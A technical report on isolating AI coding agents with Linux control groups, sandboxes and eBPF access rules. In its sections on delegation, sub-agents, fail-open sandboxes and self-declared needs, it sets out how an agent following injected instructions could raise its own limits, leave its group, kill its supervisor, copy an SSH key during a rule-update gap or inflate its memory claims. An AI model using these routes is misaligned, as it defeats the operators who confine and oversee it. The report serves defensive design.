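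3. The agent cannot raise the limits or move its processes out, which depends on who has permission to write to the group's files.
4. For the processor limit, the processes use the ordinary scheduler.
5. The kernel has no flaw that the agent can exploit.

A control group can exceed its process limit if someone with the necessary permission moves extra processes into it or lowers the limit below the current count. The kernel doesn't kill the excess processes, but it refuses to create new ones in the group until the count falls below the limit.

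*A "kill" button for control groups* (Corbet, 2021) describes a stronger guarantee, that processes in a properly configured group cannot deprive another group of its allocated memory, processor time or disk bandwidth. Proper configuration must include an allocation for the second group as well as a limit on the first.

Programs on one machine share hardware that control group limits do not divide. An agent within its quota could therefore still slow a database on the same machine by moving large amounts of data through memory. *SchedBlame* (2026) presents a tool that identifies which group kept another waiting for a processor, but the tool does not cover contention for processor caches, for the connection to memory, or between threads that share a processor core.

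In its review of earlier work, *Container Resource Allocation versus Performance of Data-intensive Applications on Different Cloud Servers* (2023) also identifies the kernel's network code, which all containers share, as a possible bottleneck. It cites a 2019 finding that memory-intensive applications can exceed their group's limit and affect every container on the server. The review describes cgroup v2 as recent, so its criticisms probably apply mainly to v1. They justify testing the limits under load, but they don't show how often v2 fails.

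### Gaps in the accounting

The kernel counts the major uses of memory, which are the memory that programs use directly, cached files, some of the kernel's own data structures and the buffers for network connections. Heo calls this tracking "not completely water-tight" and claims that it allows control only "to a reasonable extent".

When processes in several groups use the same piece of memory, the kernel charges all of it to one group, usually the one that used it first. If the second agent has already loaded a large library file, `agent-1` can read the cached copy without being charged. If `agent-1` loads the file first, the kernel charges it for the whole file, even when both agents use it. The charged group can change when the kernel drops cached data and reads it again. A group's memory figure counts these charges, so it may be higher or lower than what its processes need.

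A memory charge can also outlast the process that caused it. Some folders on Linux keep their files in memory. If the test server writes a 1 GB file to such a folder, the file takes up memory or swap until someone deletes it, even after `cgroup.kill` has ended the server and the supervisor has removed the group.

Disk writes have a similar problem. The kernel usually stores written data in memory first and writes it to disk later, and it charges all of a file's delayed writes to one group. If both agents write to the same log file at the same time, the kernel may charge much of the traffic to the wrong one. This accounting works on only five file systems, including the widely used ext4, xfs and btrfs. On any other, the kernel charges delayed writes to the root of the tree, where `agent-1`'s limit does not apply.

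The largest gap is work done by a helper service at the agent's request, because the kernel charges work to the group of the process that does it, not the one that requested it. For a database query, the kernel charges `agent-1` only for sending the query and receiving the result. A limit on the database's group can protect the rest of the machine, but it applies to the agent's and the developer's requests together.

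### Files, connections and other processes

Resource limits do not stop a process from reading a file it has permission to read, or from opening a network connection. Copying the SSH key to an outside server takes a fraction of a second and almost no memory, so it would succeed under the example settings and much stricter ones. A disk limit might delay the read slightly, but the kernel would still allow it.

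The agent could also interfere with other programs directly. A process can normally send a stop signal to any other process with the same user ID, even one in a different control group. The memory limit on `agent-1` helps protect the second agent from a memory shortage, but the first agent could still end the second with a `kill` command.

Docker's security documentation states that the purpose of control groups is to fend off some denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a system unusable by exhausting its resources. It also states that control groups play no role in keeping one container away from another's data and processes.

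To block the connection or access to the key, the supervisor needs access rules as well as resource limits. The control group can help apply these rules because the kernel already tracks which processes belong to the agent. Linux man-pages describes filters that allow or block network traffic according to the control group it comes from. They are written in eBPF, a Linux facility for loading small, checked programs into the kernel. Such a filter can apply to the agent's test server without affecting the developer's browser, even though both run under user ID 1000.

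## Who controls the group, from launch to cleanup

The 4 GB limit on `agent-1` is stored in a file. An agent that can write to that file can remove the limit by changing it to `max`, and an agent that can move its processes to another group can escape it. A *governed cgroup* prevents both because only the supervisor can change its membership, limits and attached rules. The term is a working definition for this report, and the kernel treats `agent-1` as an ordinary control group. Whether it is governed depends on who can write to its files and who runs the supervisor.

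The definition leads to three requirements:

1. The agent cannot change its group's limits or remove the attached rules.
2. The agent cannot move its processes out of the group.
3. The agent cannot replace the supervisor, so it must be unable to stop it, edit its program or rewrite its policy file.

File permissions on the group's folder can meet the first two requirements for limits and membership. The third depends on how the supervisor runs. According to *Airlock* (2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program for running and isolating agents, starts a supervisor for each agent in an environment separate from the agent's, such as a second container. The agent's environment can reach the network only through the supervisor, which adds credentials to the agent's requests and opens the real connections.

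### Who may move a process

To move a process, a program writes the process's ID to the `cgroup.procs` file of the destination group. According to Heo, a program without administrator rights needs write access to that file and to the `cgroup.procs` file of the closest group that contains both the source and destination groups.

The second condition matters when a supervisor hands part of the tree to someone else, which the kernel documentation calls *delegation*. Suppose both agents run under user ID 1000, and the supervisor has delegated `agent-1` and `agent-2` to that user. The first agent tries to move its test server into `agent-2`, perhaps to use the second agent's memory allowance. The first agent can write to `agent-2/cgroup.procs`, but the kernel rejects the move because the closest group containing both, `agents`, still belongs to the supervisor.

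Delegating `agent-1` means giving the agent write access to the folder and to its `cgroup.procs`, `cgroup.threads` and `cgroup.subtree_control` files. The agent can then create subgroups, move its own processes among them and divide its resources between them. It should not get write access to `memory.max`, `cpu.max` or `pids.max` in `agent-1` itself, because those files control how the parent group's resources are divided. If a supervisor makes the agent the owner of everything in the folder, the agent can change its own limits.

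The kernel can also enforce this boundary with a *namespace*, a feature that gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. In a cgroup namespace, `agent-1` looks like the top of the tree. If an administrator mounted the tree with the `nsdelegate` option, the kernel rejects attempts from inside the namespace to change the limits at the top. It also rejects attempts to move a process unless both its current group and its new one are visible from inside. The option covers the whole machine, and an agent in its own namespace cannot turn it off. The supervisor should also hide the files of outside groups from the agent.

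File ownership does not restrain an administrator. *CGROUP DELEGATION*, systemd's guide for developers of container managers, says that each group should have only one manager, but warns that the kernel does not enforce this rule and that the administrator account can generally do anything. An agent with administrator rights on the host is therefore not in a governed cgroup, no matter who created the group.

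### A group under the agent's own account

An agent program can often create a control group without administrator rights. On many Linux systems, systemd runs a service manager for each user and delegates part of the control group tree to it. A sample tree in Oracle's *About Control Groups and systemd* marks one of these managers as delegated. According to systemd's manual, such a manager can enable resource control for the user's own services.

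This is convenient, but the subtree belongs to the developer's user ID, and the agent normally runs under the same ID. The kernel's rules then give different results from those for a group that a supervisor owns under a separate account:

| What the agent tries | Group in the developer's own subtree | Group owned by a separate supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit on its own group | Works | Fails |
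| Move to a neighbouring group | Works within the subtree | Fails |
| Exceed a limit set above the subtree | Fails | Fails |
| Stop the supervisor with a signal | Works if the supervisor has the same user ID | Fails |
| Ask the user's service manager to start a process | Works | Works unless something blocks the request |

Freezing is also weaker, because a frozen process runs again as soon as someone moves it to a group that is not frozen. If a responder froze a suspicious agent in the developer's own subtree, another process with user ID 1000 could resume it by moving it to such a group.

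A group in the developer's subtree is still useful against accidents. It would contain a memory leak in a test suite, because the test suite does not rewrite its own limit. It would not contain an agent that follows an attacker's instructions, because that agent could rewrite the limit.

The last row of the table applies even with a separate supervisor. The agent can ask the user's service manager to start a new service. The manager gives each service its own group, so a test server started this way never enters `agent-1`. To prevent this, the supervisor has to block the agent's access to the manager or give the agent its own user ID. A separate user ID also keeps the agent from sending signals to the developer's programs.

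The supervisor also needs a suitable place for its groups. On a machine with systemd, `agents` should not sit directly under `/sys/fs/cgroup`, because systemd manages that level and the two programs could undo each other's changes. The supervisor should instead run as a service with delegation switched on:

```
agent-supervisor.service     settings managed by systemd
├── supervisor               the supervisor's own process
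└── agents                   limit of 6 GB
    ├── agent-1
    └── agent-2
```

The supervisor has its own group because the kernel does not let a group below the root both hold processes and divide memory among subgroups. If the service's configuration specifies a user, systemd makes that user the owner of the subtree. For a governed cgroup, that user must be the supervisor's account, not the developer's.

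### A safe launch

The supervisor should finish every restriction before any of the agent's code runs:

1. Create the group.
2. Write the limits and read them back.
3. Attach the access rules.
4. Put the agent's first process in the group while something still blocks it.
5. Check that the process is in the right group, then release it.

Reading the limits back catches settings that the kernel never applied. A bug report in Red Hat's issue tracker describes a machine on which, after a restart, systemd listed the processor, memory and process-count controllers as delegated, but the kernel had enabled only the last two. The processor controller stayed off until someone reloaded systemd's configuration. A group on that machine would have no `cpu.max` file, so a supervisor that ignored the failed write would start an agent with no processor limit. The comparison between the requested and actual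 limits has to allow for rounding, because the kernel may round a memory limit up to a whole number of pages, the fixed-size blocks in which it manages memory.

A new process starts as a copy of the one that created it, so the agent's process runs the supervisor's trusted code until it loads the agent program. Before loading that program, the process can give up its privileges and block until it receives a message from the supervisor. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) blocks the process this way and keeps it blocked if any part of the setup fails.

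The kernel can also create the process directly in the target group. According to the description of that change in android-kvm's *clone3*, a copy of the kernel's source history, limits and accounting then apply from the moment the process exists. If the group is already frozen, the new process starts frozen. The supervisor can inspect it in `/proc/PID/cgroup`, where PID is the process number, and then write 0 to `cgroup.freeze` to unfreeze the group. This works only with cgroup v2.

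The copy can also inherit files that the supervisor has open. Because Linux checks permissions when a process opens a file, an inherited handle to `memory.max` could let the agent raise its memory limit despite the ownership rules. The launch code should close every such file before it loads the agent program.

### Starting first and restricting later

If the supervisor uses the simpler method of starting the agent, looking up its process number and then moving it into the group, any shell the agent has already started stays in the old group. The supervisor can search for such processes, but each write to `cgroup.procs` moves only one, and the others can create more outside the group in the meantime.

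Identifying the agent by process number can also lead the supervisor to restrict the wrong program. If the agent's process exits before the move, the kernel may give its number to an unrelated program. A Linux handle called a *pidfd* avoids this because it always refers to one particular process. The launch code in *ContractWarden* uses a pidfd to connect the rules to the process behind the gate.

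Even a perfect move into the control group cannot undo what the agent did before the access rules took effect. The agent could already have read the SSH key or opened a connection that a rule on new connections will not close.

Some products leave this gap because setup often needs more access than the agent should have. GitLab lets a project define a `setup_script` that runs before an agent's job. According to GitLab's *security considerations*, the script runs outside the sandbox with access tokens of the user who triggered the job. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore influence what runs with another user's tokens. Sandboxing the agent does not protect against this, because the script has already run.

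Moving a process is also a poor way to tighten restrictions during a session. Heo discourages frequent moves because they have relatively high overhead and leave existing memory charges with the old group. To give an agent less processor time after it has downloaded unfamiliar code, a supervisor can lower `cpu.max` in the existing group.

### Groups for sub-agents

Some agents delegate part of a task to a sub-agent, a new instance with its own instructions. In the tasks that Zheng and colleagues recorded with Claude Haiku 4.5, sub-agent calls lasted about 18 seconds on average and took up 17.3% of the time spent on tools. Their own design places nested groups around individual tool calls, and a sub-agent is one kind of tool call. For the developer's agent, the nested groups might be:

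```
agent-1          limit of 4 GB, no processes of its own
├── main         the agent program
├── tests        pytest and the test server
└── helper       a sub-agent, limit of 1 GB
```

If the supervisor has delegated `agent-1`, the agent program can create `main` and `helper` and choose their limits. The 4 GB limit above them still applies, but the inner limits are less secure. If the processes in both groups run under the same user ID, the sub-agent can raise its own limit. It can also move itself into `main`, because the closest group containing both is the delegated `agent-1`.

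So the 1 GB limit protects the main agent from a sub-agent that uses too much memory by accident, but not from one that has read a malicious web page. To protect against the second kind, the supervisor has to create `helper`, keep ownership of it and start the sub-agent under another user ID. The main agent may ask for a sub-agent, but the supervisor should take the limits and access rules from its own policy, not from the request. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the main agent request a sub-agent with more access than its own.

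By default, the kernel doesn't limit how many subgroups an agent can create or how deeply it can nest them. The supervisor can limit both through `cgroup.max.descendants` and `cgroup.max.depth`. It can delegate the group without giving the agent write access to either file.

### Cleaning up an empty group

Cleanup has to happen however the session ends. The course slides from UT Austin put the command that kills the group in a block of code that runs whether the job finishes, fails or exceeds its deadline. The supervisor then writes a record of what happened. In the slides' example, the job died because it ran out of memory. The record shows one out-of-memory kill and a peak of 1 GB, the job's memory limit. Without those entries, the death would look like a timeout, because the job had used 599 seconds of processor time and its deadline was 600 seconds.

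After writing 1 to `cgroup.kill`, the supervisor can wait for the kernel to report that `populated` has changed to 0 instead of checking repeatedly. It should then save the counters, which disappear with the group's folder, before removing the access rules and the group. If it removed the rules while a process was still alive, that process could run without them. Cui and colleagues also keep a task's rules until its group is empty, and they note that an empty group shows only that the processes have ended.

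The kernel itself will not remove a group that contains live processes or subgroups, so the supervisor has to remove `main`, `tests` and `helper` before `agent-1`. A process that has exited does not prevent removal, even if its parent has not yet collected its result.

If the supervisor crashes, the kernel still enforces the limits, but nothing is running the timer or waiting to clean up. When the supervisor restarts, it should look for old groups under `agents` and kill any processes still inside, which requires it to use the same names as before. gapi, a small prototype for running agents, used to build each group's name separately in five places, including creation, cleanup and measurement. Its *cgroups* documentation (2026) explains that a difference in spelling could make cleanup miss a group, or make a measurement find nothing and report zero use. One function now produces the name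 for all five.

### When a protection cannot be applied

A system *fails closed* if it stops the agent when a protection cannot be applied, and *fails open* if it lets the agent run without the protection. Three documented cases show this choice before launch, at launch and during a session. gapi and Syva are small, early-stage projects, so they are useful as design examples but don't show how often such failures happen.

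In gapi, the failure came before launch. The program wrote a limit only if its value was greater than zero, and when it could not interpret an operator's setting, it discarded the error and left the value at zero. A mistake in the memory setting could therefore produce an agent with no memory limit and no entry in the log. gapi now returns an error that includes the setting, the value and the reason, and it uses the same code to check a configuration and to apply it. An empty setting still means no limit. That is reasonable for a general tool, but a supervisor for untrusted agents would do better to reject a missing limit or apply a default.

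GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the platform runs agents inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which restricts file and network access. If the sandbox is missing or cannot start, GitLab by default launches the agent without it and writes a warning to the job log. The agent can then connect to any address the machine can reach. A newer setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", makes the job fail instead, and individual projects cannot turn it off.

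The stricter setting checks for a command called `srt`, which prevents an accidental launch without protection. But a project with its own container image or a `setup_script` controls which program has that name, so a hostile project could supply a fake sandbox. GitLab recommends restricting network traffic outside the job as well, for example with a firewall on the machine that runs it.

GitLab's default keeps agents available when a sandbox cannot start, but it does not prevent every outage. In June 2026, projects with the default configuration could not start agents while sandboxing was active. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) attributes the failure to a configuration change that conflicted with the sandbox's network proxy. The fallback applies only when the sandbox is missing or cannot start, so it did not help when the sandbox ran but blocked a connection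 the agent needed. Testing a new configuration inside the sandbox before release would address this kind of failure without giving up protection.

Syva's protection can lapse after launch. Syva attaches access rules to groups of containers and refuses to start if its self-tests fail. The documentation of false-systems' *Syva* (2026) describes two ways protection can lapse once it is running. If Syva cannot read the kernel data it needs for a decision, it allows the operation and increases an error counter. During an update, it removes the old rules before attaching the new ones, which leaves all of them inactive for 10 to 30 seconds, long enough to copy an SSH key. Syva also accepts memory and process limits in its policy files but does not enforce them, although it warns about this at startup.

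Failing closed at launch loses little because the agent has not done any work yet. In the middle of a session, killing the agent can destroy the context the model has built up, so there is more reason to find an alternative. For an update like Syva's, a supervisor could freeze the agents' groups, replace and test the rules, and then unfreeze the groups. Some network connections might time out during the pause, but the agents could not act while the rules were being replaced.

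## Sharing memory and processor time among agents

Freezing an agent's group can also ease a memory shortage, because a frozen process stops requesting more memory. Shortages are most likely on machines that run many agents. The agents' needs change from second to second, while `memory.max` and `cpu.max` stay fixed. In February 2026, Zheng and colleagues measured these changes and presented AgentCgroup, a prototype that sets limits for each tool call and slows an agent before killing it.

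### What the agents used

Zheng and colleagues recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on 111 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software problems. The agent attempted all 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model running on a local graphics processor, and 33 of them again with Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic hosts. Each run had its own container with no resource limits, on a machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The researchers recorded memory and processor use once a second.

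Early in a run, memory use was about 185 MB, roughly what the agent program itself needs. Tool calls added bursts that lasted one or two seconds. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the sampled time but contained 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB. The bursts were less concentrated in tool calls in the larger set of runs with GLM, where tool calls took up 35.8% of the time and contained 67.3% of the bursts.

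The size of a burst depended on the command. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average, while 5% of test runs with Haiku added more than 518 MB. Both go through the same shell tool, so a single limit for shell commands would suit neither. The medical imaging task from the memory spike example peaked at 15.4 times its average memory use.

Processor use averaged only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that memory, not processor time, limits how many agents fit on a machine. However, the limiting resource depends on the work. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on heavier scientific tasks and admitted new agents whenever measured processor and memory use were both below 80%. The processors then ran at full capacity for about an hour.

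An agent's needs are also hard to predict from earlier runs. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, a 1.8-fold difference between the longest and shortest, and each produced different code changes. This is weak evidence about memory because it covers one task and measures only time. The number of exchanges with the model is better evidence, since it had almost no correlation with peak memory.

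### How many agents fit on one machine

The safest plan is to reserve enough memory for every agent's peak. At 4 GB each, 32 agents fit in 128 GB. But the medical imaging task averaged only 264 MB, so 32 such tasks would together use less than 9 GB on average, leaving most of the machine's memory unused.

A limit near the average wastes little memory but kills the task. A 264 MB limit would leave about 80 MB for the tests after the agent program's 185 MB. If the kernel killed the agent program along with the tests, the model's working context (the conversation and results so far) could be lost. Restarting is also slow, since starting the container and agent program took 31–48% of total task time in the recorded runs. The new run may take a different route to a solution.

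The third option is *overcommitment*, promising agents more memory in total than the machine has. Suppose 64 agents share the 128 GB. Their agent programs need about 12 GB, which leaves 116 GB, enough for about 30 agents to reach a 4,060 MB peak at once. Zheng and colleagues report that demand is at its peak less than 2% of the time. If the peaks were independent, only one or two of the 64 agents would usually be at their peak together. But agents that start similar tasks together may also run their tests together, so the peaks may not be independent.

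Overcommitting processor time already works at scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system on which the AI company DeepSeek runs agents for training. About 90% of its sandboxes use, on average over their lifetime, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, and single servers have run at least 3,200 containers stably. Memory is riskier to overcommit because a program that runs short of it may die, rather than just slow down as it would when short of processor time.

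Benchmark measurements suggest how much room to leave above an agent's expected needs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended memory and processor allocations. When the system killed containers that exceeded the recommended amount, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Raising the limit to three times that amount cut the failure rate to 2.1%, and removing the limit cut it to 0.5%.

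Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources made no clear difference to how many tasks it solved. Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. With no limit, the agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strict limit, partly because it could install large libraries and run heavier tests. A tight limit therefore restricts which solutions an agent can try, even when it never causes a crash.

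Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately. A supervisor could do something similar with a modest `memory.min` and a higher `memory.max`. Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0, which had fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Terminal-Bench also fixed and removed tasks in version 4.0, so the limits may not account for the whole improvement.

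### A group for each tool call

AgentCgroup puts a small wrapper program in front of the shell. When the agent program runs a command through `bash -c`, the wrapper creates a child group inside the agent's group and moves the command into it. The agent can declare how much memory the command needs, and the wrapper uses this to set the child group's `memory.high`. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and duration and removes the child group.

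With this arrangement, a supervisor can give pytest far more memory than `git status` while keeping the agent's total fixed. A hard limit on the child group also makes killing a command less disruptive, because the agent program and its conversation survive. Much of the argument against killing applies only to killing the whole container.

The wrapper handles only commands started through `bash -c`, so a compiler that the agent program starts directly would stay in the parent group. A test server that outlives its command also prevents the wrapper from removing the child group. The supervisor then has to determine whether the server is a leftover or the next tool call needs it.

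AgentCgroup uses eBPF programs in the kernel for its quickest decisions. For processor time, it uses `sched_ext`, a Linux facility for loading custom scheduling rules, to favour urgent tool calls. For memory, it uses a proposed set of hooks called `memcg_bpf_ops`, which let an eBPF program set how long a process must wait when its group exceeds a threshold. If the memory shortage continues, the design calls for freezing a low-priority group before killing anything.

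Finally, the wrapper tells the model when the kernel has killed a command or slowed it beyond recovery. It adds a sentence to the command's error output that gives the command's peak memory use and suggests a smaller job. The model can then, for example, run one test file instead of the whole suite.

### Slowing agents instead of killing them

Slowing an agent works when memory peaks are short and do not have to coincide. Suppose the two agents on the developer's machine share a 6 GB limit. The first agent's tests need 4 GB for two seconds, just as the second agent's tests grow from 1 GB to 2.5 GB. Together they would need 6.5 GB. If the supervisor delays the second agent for a few seconds, the first agent's memory use falls in the meantime and both finish.

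Pausing one agent to let another finish fails when neither can finish with the memory available. If each agent holds 3 GB and needs another 1 GB, but less than 1 GB is free, pausing one doesn't help the other, because a paused process keeps its memory. Freeing memory requires moving data to disk or killing a process.

Zheng and colleagues tested slowing low-priority sessions by replaying the memory use of three recorded agent sessions, each in its own group. The high-priority session peaked at 421 MB, and the two low-priority sessions peaked at 406 MB each. Together they needed about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one low-priority process, and two of the three sessions survived. With AgentCgroup, all three finished. Its eBPF program delayed the low-priority sessions 239 times, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer.

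In a second test, the sessions shared 1,300 MB of memory. The high-priority session's 95th-percentile wait for memory fell from 70.97 to 50.14 milliseconds, or 29%. The median wait rose by 0.3%, and total completion time fell by 1.1%. Memory was only mildly short at most, since 1,300 MB exceeds the sessions' combined peak use.

The tests show that the delay mechanism can work, but they cover a small part of the design. They used one group per session instead of one per tool call, and they left out freezing, declarations and messages to the model. The researchers also chose the priorities themselves. All the recordings came from one agent program and one benchmark, and the test machine needed a patched kernel.

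The replay ran at 50 times normal speed, which makes the result harder to apply to live agents. A two-second burst lasted 40 milliseconds in the test. The controller had less time to react than it would with a live agent, but each delay also had to last only a fraction as long. A replayed session also can't respond to a delay, whereas a live agent might rerun a command that timed out.

### Later tests and other ways to wait

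Two later papers compared AgentCgroup with their own systems, and it did much worse than in the original tests. In *TenonAgent*, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) submitted 7.2 agent tasks a second for ten seconds to a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. A batch of software tasks took 120.6 minutes with AgentCgroup and 21.3 minutes with TenonAgent. For a batch of scientific tasks, the times were 293.4 and 7.9 minutes. With no special control, the scientific batch took 43.4 minutes, including the time to rerun tasks that crashed. Zhang and colleagues attribute AgentCgroup's slowness to excessive queuing.

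For their TideSand tests, Li and colleagues adapted AgentCgroup's control loop to their own system. They measured the share of tool calls that took less than 10% longer than on a machine with reserved resources. With AgentCgroup, this share ranged from 52% to 84% across six combinations of model and benchmark. The number of calls completed per hour was within 11% of the number under plain overcommitment, so the extra control brought little benefit.

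Both papers come from developers of competing systems, who chose the test settings. Li and colleagues also tested an adaptation instead of the original prototype. Even so, the two groups found the same weakness, under heavier loads than those in Zheng and colleagues' three replayed sessions. Slowing should be brief and have a time limit, not be the main way to run a crowded machine.

Slowing a running command can also give the agent wrong information. In AlgoTune, a benchmark used in the TideSand tests, the agent tries to speed up programs and measures the results. If a neighbour takes some of the agent's processor time, a better program can look worse. Li and colleagues rescored identical final programs from 32 tasks. Scores under overcommitment differed from those on reserved resources by an average of 77%, with very wide variation. Under TideSand, the average difference was 4%.

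TideSand delays most commands before they start. A proxy between the agent program and the model holds back a reply that contains a shell command until the machine has enough free capacity. To the agent, this looks like a slow model, and the command's own timing stays accurate. Holding back a command does not free memory that other agents already hold, so both systems combine waiting with other measures:

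| Response to a shortage | Does it free memory? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or freeze a running command | No | Misleading timings and possible timeouts |
| Delay a command before it starts | No, but it postpones new demand | A longer wait between steps |
| Move an idle agent's memory to disk | Yes | Time to read it back before the next command |
| Remove an idle sandbox and rebuild it later | Yes | Rebuilding time; unsuitable if a background process must survive |
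| Return a sandbox to a checkpoint and rerun the command | Yes | Repeated work |
| Kill one command | Yes | The command's unfinished work |
| Kill the whole agent | Yes | The conversation too, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

TenonAgent removes idle sandboxes while the agent waits for the model. It keeps the conversation in a separate program and the project files on persistent storage, so removing the sandbox does not erase the model's context. Before removing a sandbox, it checks that no necessary state exists only in a running process or connection, and it keeps the sandbox if it can't confirm this. In live tests, 93.4% of the pauses between actions in software tasks passed the check, and Zhang and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy.

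TideSand saves checkpoints, contrary to Zheng and colleagues' claim that an agent's context cannot be checkpointed or moved. It freezes a container's control group, saves its processes and files, and can restore them after a shortage. It used rollback selectively, on at most 0.44% of tool calls, and processor overhead stayed below 2%. A checkpoint covers only the sandbox, so if a command had already sent a request to an outside service, rerunning it could send the request twice.

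### Whether the kernel needs new hooks

AgentCgroup's memory controls depend on kernel patches that were still under review in the latest discussion. Zhu posted version 7 of the proposal, *mm*, to the kernel's memory developers on 26 May 2026, still labelled as a request for comments. This version renamed the hook that AgentCgroup uses to set delays, so the prototype would need changes to work with it.

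Zhu gives the example of a high-priority group that holds 3 GB of memory but sits idle. With a fixed protection setting, a low-priority group completed 14,757 test operations a second. When an eBPF program withdrew the protection during idle periods, the low-priority group completed 551,083 a second, about 37 times as many. Michal Hocko, a kernel developer at SUSE, asked why a program could not change the existing setting as needed. Zhu replied that a cluster manager often owns that setting and that the adjustments need to happen quickly and last only briefly. The first reason does not apply to a machine where one supervisor owns all the settings.

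The proposal also includes a way to free memory in the background before a group reaches its limit. Arif (2026) replied to the patches in *mm*, asking whether one new setting would do this more simply than eBPF.

A supervisor program running outside the kernel could often react to a memory shortage in time if it kept a few hundred megabytes free. Zheng and colleagues argue that such a program is too slow, because it needs tens of milliseconds to notice a shortage and change a limit. But most of the bursts they measured lasted one or two seconds, and the fastest growth was about 3 GB a second, or 150 MB in 50 milliseconds. They took readings only once a second, so they may have missed faster growth between readings. TideSand checks each sandbox every 250 milliseconds, and it compensates for the delay by refusing new sandboxes once expected memory use would exceed 80% of capacity.

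On a standard kernel, a supervisor can already create a group for each tool call, set `memory.high` and freeze low-priority groups. This is somewhat slower than using a custom kernel, and the supervisor can't choose the exact length of each delay. For two agents on a developer's machine, that is probably a reasonable trade for not having to maintain a custom kernel.

### When an agent declares its own needs

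AgentCgroup lets an agent label a command `memory:high` or `memory:low` before running it. These labels conflict with zero trust if they affect how much memory other agents receive. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can label every command `memory:high`, and an uncompromised agent may do the same because it has learned that larger limits prevent crashes.

Zheng and colleagues answer that declarations are advisory and that feedback corrects underestimates. If an agent asks for too little, its command slows down or is killed, and the model receives a message with the reason. But an agent that asks for too much gets no correction, because its command succeeds. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the label also sets the command's class, and during a shortage the system protects the high class and throttles the rest. An agent would therefore benefit from exaggerating its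 needs, to the detriment of other agents.

A supervisor can safely accept an agent's declarations if they only divide an allowance that the supervisor has already set. Each command's limit would be the smallest of three amounts: what the agent declares, the most the policy allows for one command, and what remains of the agent's total. If the first agent has a 4 GB limit, a false declaration cannot raise it. But if both agents share 6 GB, the first could still take 4 GB and leave the second with 2 GB. The supervisor has to guarantee the second agent's share separately and assign priorities itself.

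As with sub-agents, the inner limits do not hold against a hostile agent if the wrapper sets them under the agent's own user ID.

Another approach is to estimate needs from past behaviour. TideSand sets aside processor time for a command based on the highest use in the sandbox's last three heavy calls. TenonAgent predicts memory use from the text of the command, the prompt and measurements of earlier actions. It identified 82.9% of the actions that went on to use more than 1,024 MB, and 77.3% of its warnings were correct. A version based only on the previous action's memory use identified 48.8% of those actions. Zheng and colleagues are therefore right that history alone is a poor guide, but prediction becomes useful when it also includes information about the command.

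Hostile agents can also influence predictions, for example by running several small commands before a large one or by giving a heavy job a harmless name. A wrong estimate does limited damage if it changes only a command's start time and the supervisor's hard limits still apply.

Messages to the model also need care, because they become part of its prompt. A supervisor that reports the name of the process using the most memory could pass on an attacker's instructions, since a process can choose its own name. A message with fixed wording and measured numbers, such as peak memory use and the memory limit, can give the model the necessary information without including text that an attacker controls.

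## Kernel access rules for each agent

Memory and processor limits don't protect the developer's SSH key, because copying it takes almost no resources. The supervisor can protect it with an access rule that the kernel checks whenever a process opens a file. The kernel identifies the process by its control group, which distinguishes agents from the developer's own programs.

### eBPF programs and LSM hooks

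An *LSM hook* is a point in the kernel where a Linux Security Module can refuse an operation before it happens. The kernel has hooks for many operations, including opening a file, creating a socket and sending a signal. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, eBPF programs can attach to the same hooks that security modules such as SELinux and AppArmor use.

With eBPF, an administrator can add a rule to a running kernel by loading a small program and attaching it to a hook. The kernel runs the program each time it reaches that hook. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel's verifier examines each program before accepting it. It rejects a program unless it can establish that the program will finish, access only valid memory and use kernel functions correctly. It does not check whether the policy is sensible, so a program that passes can still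 allow access to the wrong file.

A program attached to an LSM hook returns 0 to allow the operation or an error code to refuse it. It can add a refusal, but it cannot grant access that file permissions or another security module has denied. It keeps its data in *maps*, which are tables in kernel memory that the supervisor can fill in advance, so the supervisor does not have to answer each request.

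Only privileged users can attach these programs, as Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* explains. An agent without administrator rights cannot remove them.

### One request for the SSH key

Suppose the supervisor has attached a program to the file-open hook, and a process started by pytest tries to open the private key:

1. The process makes the system call to open the file.
2. The kernel compares the process's user ID with the file owner's. They match, so the ordinary permission check passes.
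3. The kernel reaches the file-open hook and runs the supervisor's program.
4. The program gets the ID of the caller's control group, `agent-1`.
5. It looks up this ID in a map and finds the policy for `agent-1`.
6. It looks up the requested file and finds that the policy forbids opening it.
7. It returns an error, and the process receives "Operation not permitted" instead of an open file.

The same program runs when the developer's text editor opens the key. It finds no policy for the editor's group and returns 0, so the editor works as before.

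A rule also has to identify the file. A path such as `~/.ssh/id_rsa` is easy to write, but one file can have several paths, because a *hard link* gives it a second name. Syva and ContractWarden instead identify a file by its *inode*, the kernel's record of the file, which stays the same whatever name a process uses. But many programs save a file by writing a new copy, which has a new inode, and renaming it over the old one. A supervisor that protects inodes therefore also needs a rule for the folder, or it has to update its map whenever a program replaces the file.

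### Group membership as an identity

An eBPF program on an LSM hook can ask the kernel for the caller's process name, process number, user ID or control group. They differ in how well they identify an agent:

| Identity | Can the agent change it? | Does it cover child processes? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process name | Yes, with one system call | Only if the child has the same name | Two Python agents may both be called `python3` |
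| Process number | No | No, each child has its own | The kernel reuses numbers |
| User ID | Not without extra privileges | Yes | The agent usually shares the developer's |
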